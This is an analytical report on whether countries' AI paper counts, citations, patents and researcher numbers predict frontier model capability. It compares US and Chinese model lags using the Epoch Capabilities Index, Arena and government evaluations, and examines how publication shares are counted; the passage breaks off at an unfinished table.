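# Do publication and talent indicators predict which countries reach frontier AI capability?

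## What is being predicted and how it is measured

Publication and talent indicators measure how many AI papers a country's researchers publish, how often other researchers cite them, how many authors at the leading conferences work there, and how many researchers arrive or leave. Governments, think tanks and forecasters use them to judge which countries will build the most capable AI models. The best-known collection is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its 2026 research chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), reports publications, citations, patents and the migration of researchers alongside counts of new models. China leads in research, while the United States leads in models.

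Researchers produce the ideas that lead to models, so a country with many good researchers should have good models a few years later. Papers and citations are used to measure the ideas, and headcounts and migration to measure the people. These indicators can mispredict because developers in one country can use ideas published in another, companies can keep their best ideas secret, and even a very good idea needs a great many chips to become a leading model. Checking how often this happens requires a fairly exact definition of what the indicators are supposed to predict.

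### Leading indicators and the questions they might answer

Frontier capability means the performance of the most capable AI models available at a given date. A country's frontier lag is how long its developers take to reach a capability level after the first developer anywhere reaches it.

A leading indicator is a measure that moves before the outcome and adds information that the outcome's own past doesn't contain. Let L(t) be China's frontier lag in month t, and P(t) its share of the world's most cited AI papers. The simplest forecast, called the persistence baseline, is that the lag will be the same two years later: L(t + 24) = L(t). The paper share is a leading indicator only if forecasts that use both L(t) and P(t) are more accurate, on average, than forecasts that use L(t) alone. Many statistics would fail this test, because countries already ahead in AI tend to have more researchers,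 papers and most other things.

An indicator might help predict which countries will join the leading group, which country will lead it, or how large the gap between leader and follower will be. These are separate questions, but people arguing about "who is winning" often shift from one to another.

Which country leads is the least useful outcome for testing the indicators. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and its scores up to August 2026 are consistent with that finding. A forecaster who predicted the United States in January 2023 and never changed the forecast would have been right throughout. Indicators that favoured the United States have done no better than that, and those that favoured China have so far been wrong.

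Predicting that the current leader will stay ahead works very well for countries but poorly for companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has kept the lead for much more than three months. Between September 2024 and June 2026, Google twice took first place from OpenAI and lost it, and then Anthropic took it.

The size of the gap varies, so there is something to explain, though almost all of the evidence comes from one pair of countries. Entry to the leading group involves more countries, but the answer depends on where one draws the group's boundary, and several candidates have no capability score, as the end of this section describes.

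### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They do not all use the same ones, and a hard benchmark may be trivial two years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score per model, using a method from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

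In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack analyst scaling01 (2026) explains how the fit works. Each model gets a single capability number C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope s, which captures how sharply scores rise around that point. The model's expected score on the benchmark is σ(s × (C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. Nobody has to choose benchmark weights by hand, and a model can get a capability number without having taken every test.

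Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the benchmark results and refitting the scale. For the top models, the 90% range is about three points either way.

To convert scores into a US–China gap, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model on each day and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the time between the two dates. Up to December 2025 it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

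This backward-looking gap measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. As scaling01 points out, one can also forecast how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and the two figures can differ a lot. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would not reach the estimated score of Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos Preview, until March 2027, eleven months later.

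Frontier lag, as defined above, can also be measured directly from release dates. The table lists scores set by successive American frontier models and the first Chinese model to match or exceed each one, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Level set by | ECI | Date | First Chinese model to reach it | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | Mar 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 18 months |
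| o1-mini | 136.6 | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | 142.7 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | 147.1 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | Mar 2026 | none by mid-August 2026 | | over 5 months |

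Without GPT-4, the lags in the completed rows average seven months and show no clear trend. These six observations all come from one pair of countries, and they are not independent because their periods overlap. The GPT-4 lag is sensitive to small changes in scoring. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4 in June 2024, so Epoch AI's one-point allowance would cut the lag from 18 months to about 15, and an earlier version of the scores made it 14.

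Two gaps in the ECI's coverage probably make China look closer to the United States than it is. First, Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and the leading American companies do not always release their best models. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had access to Mythos Preview about six weeks before its launch. Second, Epoch AI notes that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

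### Why the AI Index finds almost no gap

*Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, concludes that the US–China gap in model performance "has effectively closed". It reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

These figures come from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models, compare the answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a formula similar to the one for chess ratings. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

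The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's score, and it means very little because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any predicted vote. The gap is better expressed as a win rate, and by the rating formula the American model should win about 56 votes in 100 against the Chinese one, a small but real edge. The ratings also measure something different from the ECI. Voters choose the answer they prefer, often to everyday questions that both models can handle, whereas the ECI draws on tests with right and wrong answers, including many that weaker models fail.

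The claim that the lead has changed hands is less well supported than its wording suggests. One passage of the chapter puts DeepSeek-R1 five points behind the top American model in February 2025, at 1,400 against 1,405. According to another, it "briefly matched" its rival, and according to a third, it also surpassed the American systems. A five-point gap corresponds to winning about 49 votes in 100 instead of 50, so which model leads may depend on the week someone downloads the leaderboard.

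Stanford HAI itself lists reasons for caution about Arena. It cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies that can privately test or swap several variants of a model gain an advantage, and that training on Arena-style data raises scores on Arena-style tests. A high Arena ranking may therefore partly reflect adaptation to the site.

The same confusion returned in July 2026, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking. The two models are nearly level on the ECI, at 157.3 and 157.7. But Anthropic had released a better model, Claude Fable 5, in June, and it scores 162.5. The Arena result is compatible with a lag of several months because Opus 4.8 was no longer at the frontier.

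Composite indices can also disagree with each other. On the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking built from several benchmarks, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. Moonshot's own selection of 35 benchmarks was more favorable still. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, though it beat Fable 5 on only 12. The selection included 24 vision and agent benchmarks, no cyber benchmark, and hardly any serious mathematics.

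### From points to months

A score gap converts into time, and time into a score gap, at the rate the frontier rises. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, a gap of g points should correspond to 12 × g / 14 months, so 8 points is just under seven months. Non-reasoning models gained only about 6 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would correspond to sixteen months.

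Yet when Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models between January and May 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. The difference comes from how Epoch AI matches the models. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counts as having plausibly caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resampled fits. Because each score is uncertain by about three points, an open model can count as matching a rival that is probably several points stronger. If the open model's central score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

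The remaining difference of about a month probably arises because the frontier advances in jumps. A matching rule measures the lag from when a better model appears, while a trend line measures it from the earlier point when the frontier would have passed the follower's level if it had risen smoothly.

For example, Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, which the formula converts to a gap of 4.4 months.

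- Its score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). Counting from the first American model it failed to match gives 4.4 months.
- Counting from the last one it did match gives 5.3 months.
- If the lenient 5% test allowed a tie with GPT-5.4 Pro, the clock would start with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and the gap would be under three months.

All of these describe the same model on the same day with the same scores. If the published lag changes from six months to four, for example, the reason may be that the rule changed, so any test of an indicator has to use the same rule throughout.

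### Government evaluations

Governments have started to run their own tests, which have the advantage that developers do not pick the questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, and used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to plot capability over time. Its statistical model is similar to the ECI's but simpler. The chance that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty, with no slope. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

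CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models only two months old. The individual tests help explain the difference. The leading models now score between 96% and 100% in mathematics, so those tests show little difference between them. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46% and 79%. Overall, GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

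The ECI result for this model is nearly the same, at 149.2 against GPT-5's 150.0. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two institutions use partly different tests. They also roughly agree on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places it level with GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, while the ECI places it about a point below. CAISI had also found Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier leading Chinese model, to be behind the best American models in November 2025.

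The only government result for Kimi K3 is partial. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking skills and rests on a small set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran jointly with CAISI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It failed in all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of software exploit, where the strongest models succeeded in 20. The gap is wider than one would expect from the general indices, and Moonshot's own published benchmarks did not cover hacking.

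### Counting notable models, and deciding whose they are

The AI Index's other outcome measure is a count of notable models. Epoch AI's curators choose the models, which must advance the state of the art, have historical significance or be highly cited, and Stanford HAI totals them by country. For 2025, the count is 50 for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong.

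Unlike the ECI, a count of this kind is available for many countries and goes back to 2003. But using publication data to predict it is partly circular, because a model can qualify as notable by having a highly cited paper. The count also does not follow capability. In 2025, the number of new notable models fell in every major region, while the ECI frontier rose by about 12 points.

The counts also changed after publication. The chapter as first published used a snapshot of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026. The online version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), now lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models for the same year, with no stated reason for the change. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI keeps adding models to past years, as described in a footnote to the original chapter. The ratio between the two countries hardly changed (1.67 before, 1.69 after), so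 the revision barely affects a US–China comparison. It would matter more for Britain, France or Canada, where one late addition doubles the total.

Sources differ in how they assign models to countries. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. Epoch AI records a country for each organisation. The two rules give the same result for most models but very different results for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and is owned by an American company.

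Under the any-author rule, one London author on a paper about Gemini, Google DeepMind's main series of models, should be enough to credit Britain. But Stanford HAI lists one British model for 2025 and twelve from Google, so the Gemini models seem to have been credited only to the United States. Stanford HAI says that it counts DeepMind's work as Google's, but it says this only about its ranking of organisations. If Britain had been credited with all twelve Google models, it would have had up to 13 and been comfortably third.

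Britain's measured position depends on which country Epoch AI assigns to Google DeepMind, and that coding has changed. The data behind Epoch AI's US–China comparison, which end in December 2025, list Google DeepMind as both American and British. The data for its open-weight comparison of May 2026 list it as American only. Under the older coding, Britain shared the world lead in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro took the top ECI score. Under the newer one, the best British model with a score is Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, from July 2023, at 116.8. Any study that includes Britain should say which coding it uses and ideally report results under both.

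### The position in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview with entries up to November 2026, describes the United States and China as far ahead of all other countries. The detailed scores below run only to mid-August, so they omit models released since.

At that point the best American models were Claude Fable 5 (162.5), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6). China's were Kimi K3 (157.3), Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) and an August update of DeepSeek V4 Pro (155.2). The American lead was about five points, or four to five months by most of the rules above. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored higher than Kimi K3, and the best from Google, xAI and Meta all scored slightly lower. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been based elsewhere, the United States would not have led, and it is doubtful that any national statistic about papers or researchers would have shown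 the difference.

Some evidence suggests the gap has narrowed. NDTV reported a study in which Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The lags in the table above show a less clear trend, and a single strong release such as Kimi K3 can shift an average over so short a period.

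France is the only country in the next tier with a recent score of its own. Mistral Medium 3.5, from the Paris company Mistral AI, reached 142.5 in April 2026, sixteen months after the frontier passed that level with o1 in December 2024. The 14-points-a-year conversion gives the same lag, since quirks of matching matter much less over a long gap. Epoch AI's data included no stronger French model by mid-August, so the lag had grown to about twenty months.

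The United Arab Emirates looked like a contender in 2023. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B that September, with an ECI score of 111.7, but GPT-4 already had a score of 126. The newest Emirati model in the data dates from May 2024. South Korea came third in the AI Index's count of notable models for 2025 with five, four of them from LG AI Research, and Canada had one. No South Korean or Canadian developer has an ECI score, so their models could rank above Mistral's or far below them. For now, forecasters have only the count of notable models to judge whether research strength in either country has turned into capability.

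## Counting papers by country

Most claims about a country's research strength start with the number of AI papers its researchers publish. China's share of the world total in 2024 was 17.8%, 29% or 33.1%, depending on who counted, and the lowest and highest figures come from the same database.

To count AI papers by country, analysts compile a database of papers, pick out the ones about AI, identify the country each author works in, and divide the credit for papers with authors in several countries. The choices at each step are mostly reasonable, but some change the result a lot.

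### Which papers count as AI

Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 245 million publications. So does the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs an observatory on AI policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built its own database, the Merged Academic Corpus, and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes statistics from it. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus merges OpenAlex with four other sources and holds about 280 million articles. Software removes duplicates, such as a paper that appears first as a preprint and again in a conference volume.

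All three organisations need software to find AI papers. Stanford HAI starts with English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science. It then runs the CSO Classifier, a program that compares each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) warns that this method probably misses some papers from other fields that use AI methods.

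The OECD's methodological note, *OpenAlex*, describes a simpler filter that counts a paper if OpenAlex has tagged it as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". This excludes papers on computer vision or speech recognition that have neither tag, so the OECD calls its results conservative.

CSET trained a classifier on papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before a journal publishes it. Authors choose subject tags for their papers and editors correct them, so the tags amount to expert labels. The classifier learned to predict the tags from titles and abstracts, and CSET then ran it on all other papers since 2010 that have an English title or abstract. Any paper it tags as computer vision, language processing or robotics also counts as AI. CSET compared several methods in *Identifying AI Research*, and this one did much better than the others on English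 text.

The definitions produce very different totals. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) cites a count by the company Digital Science of about 60,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024. Stanford HAI counts 258,000 for the same year, and ETO's figures imply roughly 300,000 a year between 2019 and 2024. The highest total comes from a white paper by two Shanghai institutions and a unit of the publisher Springer Nature, described in Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025). It attributes 273,900 papers to China alone, more than Stanford HAI's worldwide count. That is 29% of the white paper's total, which implies about 940,000 papers worldwide.

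Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter definition in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They counted only papers from 13 leading conferences and found 106,622 over 25 years, less than half of Stanford HAI's total for 2024 alone.

A total of 60,000 or 940,000 papers means little without the definition of an AI paper used to count them. National shares depend much less on the definition, as a later comparison shows, because a broad definition adds papers from every country.

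### Papers without a country

OpenAlex identifies where authors work from the text printed beneath their names. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) describes how software tries to match that text to an institution in a public registry and takes the country from the registry. If the software finds no match, a mapping service works out the country from the text itself.

Papers are assigned to the country of the author's employer at the time of publication. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that an author's country of origin doesn't affect CSET's figures. If a Chinese citizen at Stanford moves to Beijing, the papers already published still count as American, and only later ones count as Chinese. Authors at the same large company may also list their employer differently, for example as "Google" or "Google UK". An author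 in London who writes only "Google" may count as American, so Britain's paper count probably has a version of the Google DeepMind problem described in the previous section.

Many papers can't be assigned to a country because the OECD has affiliations for only about 51% of the AI publications in OpenAlex. Some of the recorded affiliations are also wrong. A review of the database, *OpenAlex* (2025), reports that author profiles often list dozens of institutions, many of which the author never had any connection with.

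Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes papers without a country in its total, in a category called "unknown". This is the largest category, at 39.3% of 2024 papers. China has 17.8%, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. The 23.2% figure for China that press reports often cite comes from the previous year's edition and refers to 2023. Comparing the two editions makes it look as if China lost almost a quarter of its share in one year.

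It almost certainly did not, because the unknown-country category nearly doubled that year. Dividing each country's share by the share of papers with a known country removes the effect. For China in 2024, this gives 17.76 / (100 − 39.25) = 29.2%.

| Share of AI papers (%) | 2023, as published | 2023, known countries only | 2024, as published | 2024, known countries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2 | 29.2 | 17.8 | 29.2 |
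| Europe | 15.2 | 19.2 | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| India | 9.2 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| United States | 9.2 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Rest of the world | 22.5 | 28.4 | 17.1 | 28.1 |
| Unknown | 20.7 | | 39.3 | |

Stanford HAI reports that the American share fell by three percentage points, but the figures in the two editions show a fall of 1.9 points. When papers whose country is unknown are excluded, the American share rose slightly and China's did not change.

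Stanford HAI attributes the growth of the unknown category to changes in metadata. The Göttingen university library (SUB Göttingen) had already noticed the problem, and its *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* describes records that still name the authors but no longer name their institutions. Earlier comparisons had found OpenAlex about as complete as the main commercial databases.

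Leaving out the unknowns assumes that they have the same mix of countries as the rest. There are good reasons to doubt this.

- In 2023, papers of unknown country made up 20.7% of AI papers but received only 7.5% of citations, so they are more obscure than average.
- Coverage is better for papers closer to practical use. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* reports a known country for 56% of all OpenAlex papers, but for 70% of those with a link to a later patent.
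- Gaps cluster in certain journals, publishers and fields, according to research that *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) reviews. A country whose researchers favour those journals will lose more papers.
- The surviving records have changed in character. Among Chinese AI papers with a known affiliation, universities produced 84.5% in 2023 and 54.7% in 2024. No university system changes that fast, so either the mix of papers changed or the sorting of institutions did.

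If Chinese institutions produced a fraction q of the unknown papers, China's true share was 17.8 + 39.3q percent, or about 24% if q is 15% and about 35% if q is 45%. For the United States to have matched China, its share of the unknown papers would have had to exceed China's by about 27 percentage points. This seems very unlikely, so the evidence for China's lead in volume is strong, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

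The recalculated shares also agree with Digital Science's count, which uses a different database and includes less than a quarter as many papers. According to Ellis, China's AI output in 2024 matched that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. In the table, China has 29.2% and the United States and Europe together have 30.2%. This agreement suggests that the choice of classifier affects the ranking of the largest countries very little.

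### Dividing the credit

Suppose a paper has n authors, of whom n_c work in country c. Under whole counting, country c gets

W_c = 1 if n_c ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Under fractional counting by author, it gets

F_c = n_c / n.

If a paper has two authors in the United States and one in China, whole counting gives each country one credit, so the paper produces two credits. Fractional counting gives the United States 2/3 and China 1/3, for a total of one. Some analysts divide the credit by country instead of by author, which gives each country 1/2.

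Fractional counting is more complicated when an author has posts in two countries. If one of the two American-based authors also had a post in Beijing, and the database split that author's third evenly, the United States and China would each get 1/2, while their whole counts would stay the same.

Stanford HAI and ETO both use whole counting, but they seem to calculate shares differently. ETO defines a country's share as the percentage of AI articles with at least one author there, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Stanford HAI's shares for 2024 add up to exactly 100%. It probably divides each country's credits by the total number of credits, in which case China's 17.8% is not quite the proportion of papers with an author in China. The OECD publishes both whole and fractional counts.

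The counting rule affects China's share much less than the unknown papers do. According to the white paper described by Yicai, 12,200 AI papers in 2024 had authors in both the United States and China, which is 4.5% of China's total. If China got half the credit for each, its share would fall from 29% by about 0.6 percentage points. Splitting credit for papers written with other countries would reduce it further. The effect is larger for the United States because it has fewer papers, and Ellis notes that China relies less on its American, British and European partners than they do on China. Fractional counting therefore probably widens China's lead.

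This helps to explain the highest of the three figures at the start of this section. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses the OECD's fractional series, which leaves out papers without an affiliation. It gives China 33.1% of AI papers in 2024 and 35.9% in 2025, while the United States falls from 27.6% in 2000 to 12.0% in 2025. Stanford HAI's figure for China in 2024, 17.8%, comes from the same OpenAlex database. Leaving out papers without an affiliation accounts for 11.5 points of the difference. The remaining four or so come from some mixture of differences in the classifier, the counting rule and the download date, which cannot be separated using the published figures.

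In the long series, China's share rises from 4.9% in 2000 to 28.7% in 2010, drops to 17.0% in 2015, and then climbs again. The drop is more likely to come from gaps in the database than from a real decline, because OpenAlex's count of Chinese papers across all subjects also falls steeply between 2012 and 2016. Chinese AI research is also unlikely to have shrunk so much relative to everyone else's in the years when deep learning took off. Hung tested each country's series for the year in which its trend changed most, and found 2012 for China, India and the European Union. This common break may be a result of indexing, because shares must add up to 100% and missing Chinese papers would raise the other two shares at the same time.

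### Missing Chinese papers and irrelevant ones

The gaps in coverage affect China more than most countries. CSET's classifier needs an English title or abstract, Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers, and many Chinese journals are not in the databases. CSET's *Counting AI Research* describes adding China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the main Chinese-language collection, and warns that counts with and without it may differ. ETO has since lost access to those Chinese journals, as have many other organisations outside China, and advises particular caution with its Chinese figures.

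These omissions lower China's share, so ETO's figure of 25% for 2019 to 2024 probably understates China's share of all AI research. They matter less for predicting frontier capability, because the leading AI conferences publish in English and Chinese researchers with important results about language models have strong reason to publish there.

A more serious problem for prediction is that every AI paper counts the same. ETO's company table lists 1,834 AI articles for 2019 to 2024 from the State Grid Corporation of China, which runs power lines. That is more than Baidu (1,809), Meta (1,746) or Nvidia (1,614). State Grid's papers may help engineers forecast electricity demand or spot damaged equipment, but they are very weak evidence of whether China can build a leading language model.

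The mix of subjects also matters. ETO's *The state of global AI research* classes 32% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 as computer vision, 15% as robotics and 11% as natural language processing, the field from which today's leading models grew. Chinese researchers leaned towards vision and robotics, while Americans had a slight lead in language. Research on generative AI has grown quickly since then, but Stanford HAI counts only about 34,000 papers on it for 2024, or 13% of AI papers.

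A count limited to relevant papers would be a better indicator, and ETO has started to build one. It gives a language model the title and abstract of each AI paper, asks for a one-sentence summary, and then asks whether the work is relevant to developing large language models. The result depends on the model's judgement, but it leaves out most of the power-grid papers.

Incentives also inflate the counts. Hung notes that China's national AI strategy explicitly prioritized academic output. Many Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers in indexed international journals until the government told them to stop in 2020. Universities elsewhere also tie promotions and grants to publication records. Researchers can split one result into three papers, which triples its contribution to the country's count without adding knowledge. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of China's lead comes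 from this. But a government that wants to look strong in AI can raise its paper count fairly cheaply, and it can't do the same with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

AI writing tools have made papers even easier to produce. Their use has grown fastest in countries where English is not the main language, so they probably change each country's share of papers as well as the total. A team that used to publish in a Chinese journal can now produce an English version with little effort, and the English-only classifiers then count its work for the first time. The country's measured output rises although its research has not changed. Growth in paper counts since about 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of growing research strength than the same growth would have been ten years earlier.

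The newest figures are the least reliable. ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete, because papers and their metadata take time to arrive. Revisions can also change the counts for earlier years. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a 2025 overhaul in which ETO added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and dropped a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of its publications. ETO found that the lost papers were spread fairly evenly across regions and fields, but some national counts still fell because it had corrected authors' countries. A forecaster who compares this year's download with a figure from an old report may therefore mistake a revision for a change in a country's output.

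### Patents

Patent counts have the same weakness to a greater degree. According to Stanford HAI, which uses the European Patent Office's global database, China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024. The United States received 12.1%, down from a peak of 42.8% in 2015.

The United States leads in citations, however. American patents receive 51.9% of all forward citations (citations from later patents) to AI patents, against 29.8% for Chinese patents. This comparison somewhat favors the United States because it covers patents from 2010 to 2024, and the American share of grants was much higher in the earlier years. But individual American patents are also more likely to be cited. Ten years after publication, 19% have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese patents.

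Neither figure is a good guide to which countries build the best models. Patent offices apply different standards, and inventors mostly cite patents from their own country. Luxembourg ranks second in AI patents per person, between South Korea and China, probably because companies register their patents there. Frontier developers can also protect a training method by keeping it secret, whereas a patent would require them to publish it.

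### What paper counts do measure

Paper counts are a reasonable measure of how many people in a country know how to do AI research and how widely that knowledge has spread. Ellis reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, and that China has about 30,000 active AI researchers. Even if many of the papers are routine, their authors have learned to train models and run experiments, and companies can hire them. The count of institutions is harder to inflate than the count of papers, since producing 50 papers a year takes a working group of researchers.

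Counts also show quickly when a country enters the field. In the OECD series, China drew level with the United States in 2005 or 2006, long before most people regarded it as a rival in AI. Gaps in the database make the exact year uncertain, but China's rise from under 5% in 2000 is too large to be an artefact. More recently, ETO found that India's annual output of AI articles grew by 212% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 119% for China, 87% for South Korea, 35% for the United States and 11% for France.

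Yet India and France also show that entering AI research is only loosely connected with joining the leading group of model developers. India published 186,797 AI articles over those six years and France 40,424, but France has Mistral, while India does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025. South Korea, third in that chart, published only about a quarter as many papers as India. Three countries are too few to establish a rule, but the number of papers does not explain the differences among them.

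## Citations and research impact

In a tally of papers, a study of power-line faults counts the same as the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Citations help to tell the two apart, because researchers mostly cite work that they use or respond to. China's output of papers passed America's in the mid-2000s, but for years afterwards many observers, including some Chinese researchers, thought the country produced plenty of papers and few original ideas. CSET and others used citation data to test that belief.

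### How the measures work

The simplest measure is the average number of citations per paper. It favours countries whose papers are older, since those have had longer to collect citations, and countries that specialise in fields where authors cite a lot. Field-weighted citation impact (FWCI) corrects for both. For a country with N papers it is

FWCI = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / eᵢ),

where cᵢ is the number of citations to paper i, and eᵢ is the world average for papers of the same field, year and type. A computer vision paper with 30 citations scores 0.75 if similar papers average 40. A logic paper with 12 citations scores 2 if similar papers average 6. The world average is 1.

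Citations are so unevenly spread that one heavily cited paper can pull up either average. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) found in *Paper tiger?* that 3.75 million articles in leading journals had a mean of 54 citations and a median of 27.

Top-cited measures avoid this problem by recording only whether a paper clears a threshold. An analyst ranks all the papers of one year by citations, takes the top 10% or 1%, and works out each country's share of them. Some sources report a different figure, the proportion of a country's own papers that clear the threshold. Physics World's *China overtakes the US in terms of research quality, finds study* describes this second figure, for the top 1%, as a common measure of a nation's research quality. The two are easy to confuse. If a country has a share p of all papers and a share s of the top 10%, then the proportion of its own papers in the top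 10% is

r = 10% × s / p.

r is above 10% only when the country has a larger share of the most cited papers than of all papers. The top 100 is the most selective measure in common use, covering about 0.04% of the 258,000 AI papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose researchers worldwide publish 10,000 papers in one field in one year. The top 100 receive 300 citations each, the next 900 receive 40 each, and the other 9,000 receive 5 each, for an average of 11.1. Country A publishes 3,000 of these papers, with 25 in the top 100 and 335 in the next 900. Country B publishes 1,000, with 30 in the top 100 and 150 in the next 900. Country A has more papers in the top 10% (360 to 180), but Country B has more in the top 1% (30 to 25) and averages more citations per paper (19.1 to 11.4).

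| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the top 10% | 36% | 18% |
| Share of the top 1% | 25% | 30% |
| Own papers that reach the top 10% | 12% | 18% |
| Average citations | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| FWCI | 1.02 | 1.72 |

Country A leads in papers and in its share of the top 10% of most-cited papers, and country B leads on every other measure. For forecasting, the top 1% is the better guide if a few breakthroughs decide which countries reach the frontier, and the top 10% is better if getting there takes a large number of competent researchers.

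### China and the United States

On broad measures, China caught up around 2019. KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* reports a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier, in which the United States had 629 AI papers in the most cited 10% in 2012 and China had 425. China moved ahead in 2019 and had 7,401 by 2021. CSET found that China's output in the top 5% rose from half of America's in 2010 to the same level in 2019. China may also lead in the top 1%. Shukla (2023) reports in *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others* that Chinese papers in this group outnumbered American ones by two to one in 2022.

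The United States still leads in the 100 most-cited AI papers, but its margin is shrinking. Stanford HAI counts a paper once for each country with a contributing author, so the yearly figures for all countries add up to more than 100.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
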